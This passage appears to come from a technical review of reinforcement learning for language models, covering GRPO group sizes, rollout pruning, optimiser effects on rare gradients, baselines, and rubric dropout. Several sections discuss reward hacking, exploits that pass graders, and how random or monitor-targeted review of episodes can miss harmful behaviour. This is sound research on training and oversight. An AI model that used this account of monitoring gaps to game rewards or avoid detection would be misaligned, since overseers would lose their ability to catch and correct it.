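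The total rose at every group size. With small groups, the policy changed slowly and correct actions kept much of their initial probability. With intermediate groups, the total rose quickly, but the policy concentrated on a few correct actions and the others lost most of their probability. Correct actions kept nearly all of their initial probability throughout training only with groups of 131,072, which is more than one rollout per action. At that size, the chance of missing a typical correct action is below one in 1,000, according to the formula.

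They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with five group sizes. In the table, pass@1 is average accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@256 allows 256 attempts. The last column gives the drop in log-probability, in nats per token, for 1,263 correct responses that the untrained model could produce, but only with especially low probability.

| Rollouts per prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss on rare correct responses |
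|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| 8, with F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

Pass@1 rose steadily with group size, while pass@256 fell to its lowest point at eight rollouts. The model trained with groups of eight was more than three times as accurate as the untrained model on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. A drop of 0.68 nats per token means the typical token in the rare responses became about half as likely. The model might still reach the same solutions in different words, so this column alone does not show that it can no longer reach them.

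The sweep fits the theory only roughly. The formula's value for a one-in-1,000 solution barely changes between 8 and 32 rollouts, so better coverage can explain the recovery at 32 only for considerably more common solutions. A second experiment suggests another cause. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small model on mazes in which only one path counted as correct. Under GRPO, the model's success over many attempts often fell early in training, even though updates had no alternative correct path to miss. Training on some prompts had apparently reduced success on others.

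Plyusov and colleagues limit their theoretical claim to a single update on a single prompt with pass-or-fail rewards. They use the language-model sweep only to test whether similar trends appear in practice, and they do not offer a general rule for choosing the group size.

Larger groups have worked elsewhere. Liu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 rollouts per prompt. When they raised the number of rollouts to 512, it improved again. The larger groups also used the hardware better and nearly doubled throughput. But sampling more rollouts per prompt can also lead to earlier reward hacking, because exploits turn up sooner.

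### Giving less weight to easy groups

F-GRPO, the remedy that Plyusov and colleagues propose, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of correct rollouts)^γ,

usually with γ = 0.5. In a group of eight, the factor is 0.94 if one rollout is correct and 0.35 if seven are. Updates that mostly reinforce common solutions therefore become smaller. With eight rollouts per prompt, pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 70.3, about the same as GRPO with 32. Across three models and three training methods, it rose by 3.9 points on average on mathematics problems, and pass@1 never fell.

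Smaller updates account for much of F-GRPO's gain in the main experiment. Plyusov and colleagues kept GRPO but cut the learning rate by 32% to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates. This raised pass@256 on mathematics to 69.2, a gain of 5.1 points compared with F-GRPO's 6.2. On other kinds of task, the lower learning rate gained only 2.0 points compared with F-GRPO's 7.4, so the choice of which groups' updates to shrink mattered more there.

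F-GRPO is biased relative to GRPO because it deliberately changes the expected gradient, but it preserved more of the rare correct responses. It still adds no direct evidence about solutions the group didn't sample. It also cuts the penalty for cheating to 35% of its usual size when seven rollouts solve a task honestly and the grader catches the eighth cheating. But if an exploit is the only one of the eight to pass the grader, it keeps 94% of its reward signal.

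Yang and colleagues also shift weight towards hard prompts, but they judge difficulty partly from the model's results on earlier batches. Reweighting based on the current group alone has no effect when every rollout in that group fails.

### When no rollout succeeds

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu et al., 2026) describes a small test of that situation. An agent had to press three coloured buttons, and only one of the 18 possible sequences earned a reward. Before training, the agent mostly chose green-blue-red or red-blue-green.

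When the right code was green-blue-red, the model started with a success rate of 60%, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised it to 100% within eight updates. When the right code was red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no success, so the rewards gave no gradient and the success rate was still zero after eight updates. Uniform guessing among the 18 sequences would miss the code in only about one in two million groups of 256. The model missed it because it kept repeating its most probable sequences.

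The two runs differed in both the code and the group size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of group size. They show that a large sample can miss an option even when the set of options is tiny. Gou and colleagues point out that an agent that remembered its failures could find the code in at most 18 attempts.

Some methods make better use of rare successes. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, average the gradient over the successful rollouts only, dividing by their number instead of by N. They prove that this estimate is unbiased, but its target depends on N. For a prompt with success rate p, the expected gradient is the ordinary gradient of p multiplied by

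(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p.

At a success rate of one in 1,000, the factor is about 16 with 16 rollouts and 632 with 1,000 rollouts. As the number of rollouts grows, it approaches 1,000, the weight from maximising the log-probability of success. So using more rollouts changes what the method optimises as well as making its estimates more precise.

In an image classification test, ordinary REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image, while the new method came close to exact likelihood training. Like REINFORCE, the new method makes no update when every rollout fails.

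### Dropping rollouts after generating them

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) generates n rollouts for a prompt but trains on only m of them to save memory during updates, choosing the subset whose rewards vary most. The paper proves that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring rollouts and some of the lowest-scoring ones. With pass-or-fail rewards, half the subset passes and half fails, but if there are too few passes or failures to fill half the subset, the rule keeps all of the scarcer kind.

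This selection is biased. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it changes the distribution of rollouts and may be unsuitable where training must follow the current model's distribution. Choosing m rollouts at random would give, on average, the same update as GRPO with a group of m.

In several of their experiments, n was 64 and m was 16. If 4 of 64 rollouts pass, the rule keeps all 4 passes and 12 of the 60 failures, which raises the share of passes from 6% to 25%. The method then recalculates the advantages within the subset. As a result, the passes together have 1.8 times as much weight in the update as they would have had in the full group.

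The effect on a rare behaviour depends on what else is in the group. In this example, the system always keeps an exploit that passes the grader, but it keeps a penalised behaviour among the failures one time in five if it breaks ties at random. If 60 rollouts pass and 4 fail, the odds are reversed.

With finer-grained rewards, the rule can completely exclude a rollout whose reward is middling. Xu and colleagues rewarded correctness and formatting separately, so a well-formatted wrong answer could receive a middling reward. As with a length limit, no weighting of the remaining rollouts could then correct for the exclusion.

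Average accuracy did not fall. The method reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster in every setting. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark, its biased selection rule also did better than random selection, which is unbiased.

*Dynamic pruning* combines selection with correction weights. In *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) always keep rollouts whose advantage is larger in size than the group's average. They drop each of the others with a fixed probability, up to 90%, and give those of them that remain a correspondingly larger weight. They prune prompts in a similar way, based on the size of the advantages from the model's last attempt at each prompt. They prove that pruning leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the PPO clip is left out.

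In a group of five rollouts with one success, the success has an advantage of 2 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. At the 90% setting, the method always keeps the success and keeps each failure with probability 0.1 and a weight of 10, for an average of 1.4 rollouts. If the rollouts' gradients are equally large and point in unrelated directions, this adds 30% less variance than keeping the same number at random. Because the method favours whichever outcome is in the minority, it always keeps a penalised behaviour on an easy prompt. On a hard prompt with many failures, it usually drops the same behaviour and occasionally counts it ten times.

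On Qwen3-4B, the 90% setting made training 2.37 times as fast and raised accuracy on the MATH test from 77.0% to 80.2%. Unbiasedness cannot explain the gain, because the corrected estimate has the same average as before and normally more noise. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to selecting informative rollouts more often, but their weights cancel this out on average. Clipping or the added randomness may have contributed, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

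### Checking a random share of episodes

The same arithmetic applies when the grader's time is limited. Suppose a fast test scores every episode, but only a slow reviewer, human or AI, can recognise a certain kind of harm. A developer might send a random 5% of episodes to the reviewer and multiply each penalty by 20. The expected penalty is then the same as if the reviewer had checked everything.

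If one in 10,000 episodes is harmful, a run of 100,000 episodes contains 10 harmful ones on average, and a reviewer who checks a random 5% of the run sees an average of 0.5. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), so about 61% of runs penalise nothing. Another 30% penalise one case as if it were 20, and 9% penalise two or more. To bring the chance of missing every case below 1%, the reviewer would have to check about 46% of the episodes.

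An unchecked harmful episode keeps its score from the test, so if the harmful action helped the agent pass, training reinforces it. Large penalties in a minority of runs balance this on average. In the other 61% of runs, training reinforces every harmful episode that passed the test and penalizes none of them.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the weight. If the developer subtracts 20 from the reward before this division, a lone low score in a group of eight otherwise identical scores always gets an advantage of −2.65, however low it is. The checked episodes then receive an ordinary penalty, and the expected total is only a twentieth of what it should be. Weighting the penalty's contribution after the division avoids this, but it brings back the large and infrequent updates.

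Checking fewer episodes can work much better if the choice is not uniform. Suppose a cheap monitor flags 2% of episodes and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The reviewer checks all 2,000 flagged episodes with a weight of 1, and a random 3,000 of the remaining 98,000 with a weight of about 33. The number of reviews is still 5,000, and the estimate is still unbiased because every episode has a known chance of review. (Over-sampling rare cases by design relies on the same principle.)

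| | All checked | Random 5% | Targeted 5% | Targeted 5%, monitor catches none of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weighted count | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 14 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Chance of no penalty | 0.005% | 61% | 0.01% | 74% |
| Chance of a count of 20 or more | 0.3% | 39% | 3% | 26% |

With a good monitor, targeted review almost never misses the behaviour entirely, and it takes no more reviewing than random review. If the monitor doesn't flag the harm, targeted review does worse than random review, because the reviewer spends most of their time on the wrong episodes. The proof of unbiasedness holds in both cases, so the developer has to test the monitor separately on the kinds of harm that matter.

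## From one unbiased estimate to a trained model

Proving that a gradient estimate is unbiased covers only that estimate, not the step the optimiser computes from it or the effect of thousands of steps. An optimiser can weaken large, infrequent gradients far more than small, steady ones. Chance differences between runs also grow over many steps, so a typical run can end far from the average of all runs even if every gradient estimate is unbiased.

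### Clipping the whole gradient

A common behaviour might contribute a gradient of 1 at every step, while a rare one contributes 1,000 once in 1,000 steps, perhaps because a shortcut gave its few surviving examples large weights. Without clipping, both add up to 1,000 over those steps, so their average gradients are the same.

Gradient clipping replaces the estimate ĝ with

min(1, c/‖ĝ‖) · ĝ,

where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of the whole gradient and c is the limit. With c = 1, the common behaviour keeps its gradient of 1 at almost every step. The rare behaviour's 1,000 shrinks to 1, so its average falls to a thousandth of the correct value. The common behaviour also loses nearly all of its gradient in the one step that the rare behaviour dominates, but that is only 0.1% of its total.

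Clipping can shorten a gradient but doesn't change its direction, so with exact gradients it only slows training. With sampled gradients it also changes the average direction, because it shrinks some samples more than others. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) proves that training can then stall at a point where the true gradient is still about as large as the smaller of σ and σ²/c, where σ² is the variance of the sampled gradient and c is the clipping limit. Smaller steps do not remove this error. Larger batches reduce it by lowering σ², and raising c also reduces it once c exceeds σ. The paper also mentions earlier work on privacy-preserving training, where underrepresented classes had larger gradients and clipping therefore affected fairness.

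*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which gradient clipping completely removes a rare case's effect on the result of training. The loss is x²/2 most of the time and (x + r)²/2 in a fraction ω of cases, so the average loss is lowest at x = −rω. The clipping limit is a quantile of the gradient sizes, chosen so that only the rare case exceeds it. If x starts at or above 0, training settles at 0, as it would if the rare case did not exist. With r = 1,000 and ω = 0.001, the best value is −1.

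Clipping does not always do such damage. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) shows that the average clipped step still points in a useful direction if the noise has a fixed bound and the clipping limit is large enough relative to that bound. A method with occasional weights of 1,000 would need a very high limit to meet this condition. *U-Clip* (2023) stores the part of the gradient that clipping removes and adds it to the next gradient. If the rare gradient arrived alone, this method would apply 1 unit immediately and the other 999 over the next 999 steps. This restores the average, but the model may have changed by the time the last units are applied.

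### Adam and rare, large gradients

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant, AdamW. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, give its update rule and the usual settings. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

It then moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. (A correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant in the denominator do not matter here.)

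Take a parameter that receives only the common behaviour's gradient of 1. Both m and v settle at 1, so it moves one learning-rate unit per step and 1,000 units in 1,000 steps. For a parameter that receives only the gradient of 1,000 once every 1,000 steps, the calculation is:

1. Between two of these gradients, v decays to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its value. Each new one adds 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. Just after a large gradient, v therefore settles at 1,000/(1 − 0.37), or about 1,580, and √v is about 39.8.
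2. The large gradient raises m to 100, so the first step is 100/39.8, or about 2.5 units.
3. Each later step is about 0.9 times the one before, so the steps add up to about ten times the first, or 25 units.

The first parameter moves 1,000 units and the second moves 25, although their gradients have the same average. The size of the large gradient cancels out because it multiplies both m and √v. A gradient of 1 once every 1,000 steps would also move the second parameter 25 units, so an inverse-probability weight of 1,000 would have no effect on it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) makes the related point that AdamW and a newer optimiser, Muon, make updates largely insensitive to the gradient's overall size.

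Real parameters are shared by many behaviours, which weakens this effect. Suppose other behaviours add noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the same parameter. This noise keeps √v near 100, so a steady gradient of 1 moves the parameter about 10 units in 1,000 steps and the rare gradient of 1,000 moves it about 9. Adam is then nearly unbiased between the two. But the noise typically moves the parameter by about 32 units, which hides both signals.

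Adam can also move a parameter in the wrong direction. Suppose a test pushes a parameter up by 1 at every step, while a rare, heavily weighted penalty pushes it down by 20,000 once every 10,000 steps. The average gradient is about −1, so the parameter should go down. But Adam divides each push by √v, which jumps to about 632 when the penalty arrives, so the penalty moves the parameter down by only about 32 units. √v then decays to about 4 by the end of the cycle, and the small upward pushes move the parameter up by about 460 units in total. With a penalty of 6,000 every 3,000 steps, the parameter still moves slightly the wrong way (36 units up and 31 down).

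Reddi and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is possible. In their example, two of every three gradients are small and point the wrong way, and the third is large enough to outweigh them. A version of Adam with a very short memory scales the large gradient down and ends at the worst point in the allowed range. They also proved that for any fixed settings of the usual kind, including 0.9 and 0.999, Adam fails to reach the optimum on some simple random problem. Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example with a penalty of 20,000, this keeps √v at 632, and the parameter moves down by about 16 units per cycle, as it should.

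Reinforcement learning may not need Adam. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) trained language models on automatically checked rewards with Adam's two running averages removed, separately and together, and the models performed as well as with AdamW or better. Removing both leaves plain gradient descent, which multiplies the estimate by a fixed learning rate. This preserves the estimate's average if nothing clips the gradient, but it also applies the gradient of 1,000 in full, in a single step.

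### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO introduces a nonlinear operation before the optimiser, when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The divisor comes from the same few rollouts as the rewards themselves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of G rollouts pass, the group's update is exactly

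s · (average of ∇log p over the passes − average of ∇log p over the failures), with s = √(k(G − k))/G.

Here s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the multiplier would be s² instead of s. Because s is never above one half, the division enlarges every update, and does so by the largest factor when only a few rollouts pass or only a few fail.

Plain REINFORCE maximises the probability p of success on a prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a prompt that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts gets about 16 times the weight of one that it solves half the time.

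Groups used in practice are too small to reach that ratio. The table gives the average weight on the gradient of p, calculated from Bay and Yearick's formula.

| | Success rate 1 in 2 | Success rate 1 in 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division, any group size | (G − 1)/G | (G − 1)/G | 1 |
| Division, groups of 8 | 1.86 | 2.64 | 1.4 |
| Division, groups of 64 | 1.98 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Division, very large groups | 2 | 31.6 | 16 |

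A developer who changes the group size therefore also changes the objective. Using the measured difficulty of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while the version without the division stalled. But Yang and colleagues prove that the division only rescales the bias in groups that contain both passes and failures, without correcting it, because the standard deviation comes from the same selected groups.

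Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one of these objectives to another. The objectives all have the same optimum for a single prompt, and a model flexible enough to solve every prompt perfectly would maximise all of them. The choice matters when prompts compete for the model's capacity or when training stops early.

### When a biased estimator did better

In August 2026, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, derived an unbiased estimator for a new objective but used a biased one in their main experiments. Write f for the probability that the model fails a problem. Their method minimises f + f² + … + f^T, averaged over problems. This is equivalent to minimising the expected number of attempts until the first success, counting no more than T + 1 attempts. The gradient for each problem then has the weight

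1 + 2f + 3f² + … + T f^(T−1).

With the paper's setting of T = 4, a problem the model always fails has a weight of 10, and one it always solves has a weight of 1.

The biased version estimates f from the whole group and puts the estimate into the formula. This is biased because raising an estimate to a power and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first, and because each rollout affects its own weight. The unbiased version calculates a rollout's weight and baseline using only the *other* rollouts in the group. It estimates each power, such as f³, as the share of all sets of three other rollouts in which all three fail.

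When one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 10 under the unbiased version and 6.8 under the biased one, so the unbiased version is more sensitive to a lucky success. Zhang and colleagues chose the biased version because they expected less noise and more stable gradients from a small number of rollouts.

In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 16 problems per batch, with eight rollouts each. The biased version averaged 47.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 45.0%. The unbiased version did 1.5 points worse than GRPO. The researchers then doubled both the batch size and the maximum response length:

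| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% |
| Unbiased, T = 4 | 48.3% |
| Unbiased, T = 3 | 49.2% |
| Biased, T = 4 | 49.5% |

The gap between the two versions with T = 4 shrank from about 4 points to 1.2. This fits the theory that variance matters less as the sample grows, but the longer responses may also have contributed. The scores have no error bars, and the researchers selected each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks. The experiment is still a useful counterexample to the idea that removing bias must improve a trained model. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the biased version is the better choice for a rare behaviour.

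### A zero gradient that still moves the model

Suppose the optimiser is plain gradient descent, so that nothing distorts the average. A model shows some behaviour with probability p = 0.01, and every rollout earns a reward of 1, with no baseline, whether or not it shows the behaviour. Let θ be the *log-odds* of the behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)). We update θ after every rollout with a step size of 1.

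A rollout that shows the behaviour changes θ by the derivative of log p, which is 1 − p. A rollout without it changes θ by the derivative of log(1 − p), which is −p. The expected change is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0.

The reward gives no reason to change the behaviour's frequency, and the expected gradient is exactly zero. But no single update is zero. One occurrence adds 0.99 to the log-odds, which raises p from 0.01 to about 0.026. One absence subtracts 0.01, which lowers p to about 0.0099. The average probability after one step is

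0.01 × 0.0265 + 0.99 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.01007,

an increase of about 0.7%. The average rises even though the average log-odds stay the same, because at low probabilities an increase in log-odds changes p by more than an equal decrease does.

Most runs go the other way. Each absence raises 1/p by about 1, so after t absences in a row p is about 1/(100 + t). The chance of 100 absences in a row is therefore

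(99/100) × (100/101) × … × (198/199) = 99/199,

which is almost exactly one half. These runs end with p near 1/200, or 0.005, half the original rate.

The average log-odds across all runs must stay at −4.6. Since half of the runs end near −5.3, the others must average about −3.9. In about half of those others, the behaviour occurs more than once, and each occurrence makes the next more likely. A few runs therefore reach much higher probabilities and raise the average, while the median run ends with the behaviour rarer than it was at the start.

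For a small p, a step size η and T rollouts, the chance of no occurrence is about

(1 + ηTp)^(−1/η).

With very small steps this becomes e^(−Tp), the chance of no occurrence when the rate is fixed. For a behaviour that starts at one in 100,000, the chance of no occurrence in a million rollouts rises from 0.005% at a fixed rate to 9% with a step size of 1, because each rollout without the behaviour makes it a little rarer.

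An unbiased shortcut can widen the gap between the average run and the typical run. Keeping a random tenth of the rollouts and giving each a weight of 10 has the same effect as using a tenth as many rollouts with a step size ten times as large.

| | Every rollout used | One tenth kept, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in log-odds per step | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after one occurrence in the update, starting at 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
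| Runs with no such occurrence in 100 steps | 50% | 93% |
| Typical final probability in those runs | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With the shortcut, a behaviour that the model initially shows 1% of the time becomes one it shows almost always in about 7% of runs. In the other 93%, the rate falls to about 0.5%. The reward did not depend on the behaviour, and the estimate was unbiased at every step.

A baseline of 1 would stop this drift, since every advantage would be zero. GRPO's group average does the same when all rewards in a group are equal. But if rewards differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, a harmless habit may by chance appear in the only successful rollout of a group and become more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this effect of finite groups with genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance even if it doesn't affect survival. The paper treats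 the effect as separate from errors in the reward, so a perfect grader would not remove it.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern in a small simulation with three equally correct answers. Even when the answers started with equal probabilities, random sampling slightly favoured one, GRPO amplified the difference, and the model ended up giving almost only that answer. It almost never sampled the other two again, and the paper describes the collapse as irreversible from that point. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout.

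### Baselines with equal variance and different outcomes

In the constant-reward example, a baseline of 1 gives the lowest variance. Baselines of 0 and 2 produce advantages of +1 and −1, so their gradients have the same variance and the same average of zero, but their effects over time are opposite. With a baseline of 0, each occurrence makes the behaviour more likely to be sampled again. With a baseline of 2, an occurrence lowers the probability from 0.01 to about 0.004 and each absence raises it slightly, so the process corrects itself.

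Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect with *bandit* problems, in which a policy repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or arms, and each arm has its own reward. They mostly used the *natural policy gradient*, which changes the chosen action's logit by

step size × (reward − baseline)/(probability of the action).

Dividing by the probability speeds up learning when gradients are exact, but it also makes the update very large when the policy samples an unlikely action.

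Their main example has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with a probability of about 0.6% for the best arm, 12% for the second and 88% for the worst, so choosing the best arm is a rare behaviour. They calculated the baseline that minimises the variance at each step, and also tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which have the same variance as each other. In plots of 15 runs for each baseline, every run with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the second arm.

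They prove that the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of leading permanently to a worse arm in this problem, so the result was not an accident of the 15 runs. Another baseline, with higher variance, leads to the best arm with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and choosing the second arm then makes that arm more likely. The policy may commit to it before it has tried the best arm often enough. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, every possible draw raises the probability of the best arm, because choosing the best arm makes it more likely and choosing either of the other two makes that arm less likely.

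GRPO cannot supply such a baseline for an arm it has not sampled. Its baseline is the group's average reward, which is below 0.7 when the group contains only the second and third arms, so the update reinforces the second arm. Setting the baseline between 0.7 and 1 would require knowing that a better arm exists.

Chung and colleagues call behaviour *committal* when an update makes the sampled action more likely regardless of that action's quality. A simpler test has two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so even the worse arm has a positive advantage. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5% ended on the worse arm with the smallest of three step sizes, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

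Another experiment used a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal in the farthest room. Baselines of equal variance again gave different results over 50 runs. The lowest baseline led to policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more and kept their actions more varied, but did not fully settle on the best route.

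### How quickly a policy commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity. Choose one action a and suppose that the policy happens to sample it at every step. Let π(t) be the probability of a after t updates. The *committal rate* of the training method is the largest exponent α for which

t^α × (1 − π(t))

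stays bounded. (Strictly, it is the supremum of such exponents.) If 1 − π(t) shrinks like 1/t, the committal rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite, and if it never approaches zero, the rate is 0.

They prove that a method can be certain to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The reason is the chance of sampling the same action forever, which is the product of all the π(t). If 1 − π(t) is 1/(t + 1)², the product is

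(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = 1/2,

so half of all runs never try anything else. If 1 − π(t) is 1/(t + 1), the product is (1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × …, which falls to zero. Every run then eventually tries another action, although the wait can be long.

The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate and can therefore fail permanently. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The constant-reward example is on the same boundary, since p falls like 1/(100 + t) while the behaviour is not sampled. The behaviour is certain to appear eventually, but after 1,000 steps it still has not appeared in 9% of runs.

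A rate of at most 1 is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that never updates the policy has a rate of 0 and never finds the best action. Mei and colleagues also prove that, under some further conditions, a method with no outside information about which action is best cannot both reach the best policy with certainty and have any chance of settling on a single action faster than 1/t. Training several models independently and keeping the best makes failure less likely, but a choice based on average reward will barely take a rare behaviour into account.

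In these theorems, the best policy is the one with the highest reward. If an exploit scores higher than honest work, a method that always finds the best policy will therefore find the exploit.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), by several of the same researchers, examines why baselines help. They prove that the natural policy gradient with a *value baseline*, the policy's own expected reward, reaches the best action with probability 1. Its expected shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why the baseline helps.

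The baseline works by making the updates smaller. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy chooses an action 99.9% of the time, its expected reward is within 0.001 of that action's reward. The advantage of choosing the action again is therefore at most 0.001. As the policy becomes more certain, each repetition adds less to the action's logit, and the total probability of the alternatives, 1 − π(t), cannot shrink faster than about 1/t. Without the baseline, every repetition adds roughly the same amount to the logit, and that probability shrinks exponentially.

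GRPO's group average approximates a value baseline, which makes updates smaller, but dividing by the standard deviation can undo part of that reduction. If a group samples the arm with reward 0.7 seven times and the arm with reward zero once, each of the seven samples has an advantage of 0.09 before the division and 0.38 after it.

The guarantee can also take a very long time to have any effect. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best had 0.95. The policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action. Its reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it moved to the best action.

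### Smaller steps and larger batches

Developers may be able to keep runs close to the average path by using small steps and large batches. The lecture notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent* give the standard calculation for a parameter with a simple quadratic loss. If the step size is η, the batch size is B and a single sample's gradient has variance c, each update adds η²c/B to the variance of the parameter. The loss also pulls the parameter back towards its optimum, so the variance eventually stops growing.

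A behaviour that does not affect the reward has no such pull, and its variance grows with every update. For a fixed total amount of movement, steps a tenth the size require ten times as many updates, and the final variance is a tenth as large. In the constant-reward example, 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1 leave about 0.1% of runs without an occurrence, compared with 50% after 100 updates with a step size of 1. Most runs end with a probability between 0.007 and 0.014. The reply is therefore correct, but this improvement requires ten times as many rollouts, and shortcuts exist to avoid generating them.

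A penalty for drifting from a reference model pulls the trained model back towards it, but for a rare behaviour, the pull on the log-odds is roughly proportional to the behaviour's probability. The pull is about a thousandth as strong at a probability of one in 100,000 as at one in 100, so the penalty does little to prevent a rare behaviour from disappearing.

The best estimator also depends on batch size. PPO's value model adds bias but reduces noise, so under the assumptions of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, PPO can do better with small batches and GRPO with large ones.

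Neither remedy fixes every bias from the optimiser. The clipping error that Koloskova and colleagues describe remains however small the steps are. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) proves that for any batch size smaller than the full data set, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge. Reinforcement learning of a language model can't use a full batch in practice, because that would require sampling every possible response. These are worst-case results, so larger batches may still help in most real runs.

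Another remedy, from Chung and colleagues, is to sample every action with some minimum probability and correct for this with importance weights. They prove that, with any bounded baseline, even the natural policy gradient then reaches the best action. Mei and colleagues call such a minimum impractical when there are many actions, as there are for a language model.

The theorems on baselines and committal rates mostly concern policies with a separate logit for every action, and Mei and colleagues also assume rewards without noise. In a language model, behaviours share parameters and can affect one another. The counterexamples prove that unbiased gradients and low variance do not guarantee the best outcome, but they do not show how often a real training run loses a rare behaviour or adopts one by chance.

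## Measured cases of rare behaviours that spread or vanished

In theory, an unbiased shortcut can make a rare behaviour spread in some runs and vanish in others. To test this directly, researchers would train the same model many times with and without the shortcut and count the rare behaviour in every run. No published study appears to have done all of this. Sang and colleagues ran NAT five times and found mostly wider confidence intervals than with full training, but they measured accuracy, not rare behaviours. Plyusov and colleagues measured the loss of rare solutions, but mainly as they varied GRPO's group size, which also changes what GRPO optimises.

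Most documented cases have other causes, such as a flawed reward or missing training data, but they still show how rare behaviours change during real training and how much the result depends on chance.

### Random gaps in the reward

In *Rubric Dropout*, the study closest to a direct test, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. At every step, their method leaves a random share f of the criteria out of the reward, using the same selection for all rollouts in a group.

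Write wₖ for the weight of criterion k and δₖ for how far a rollout's result on that criterion lies above the group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout's advantage is proportional to Σ wₖ δₖ. If the method drops each criterion independently, the average over all random selections is

(1 − f) Σ wₖ δₖ,

with a variance of f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² δₖ². The average is the full advantage times a constant, so dropping criteria adds noise without favouring any behaviour. The noise is greatest, relative to the advantage, when the advantage depends on a single criterion.

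Reward hacking decreased when Yang and colleagues dropped about half the rubric's criteria. They also scored answers with a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much and was not used in training. With the full rubric, their 8-billion-parameter model's science score from this judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell, averaging 50.4% late in training. Dropping the criteria raised the late average to 57.4% and reduced the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected from 37.3% to 29.5%.

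GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the average, so this does not show that unbiased noise protects against exploits. Suppose the rollouts in a group differ on only one criterion. If the reward includes that criterion, they get the same advantages as with the full rubric, because the division removes any difference in scale. If the reward omits it, every advantage is zero. When f is one half, the average advantage is therefore half its value under the full rubric. A rollout that beats its group on every criterion keeps its full advantage whichever criteria are missing. So even on average, the method weakens a trick that satisfies one criterion relative to a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues note that their formula applies only before the division and offer the noise explanation as an intuition.

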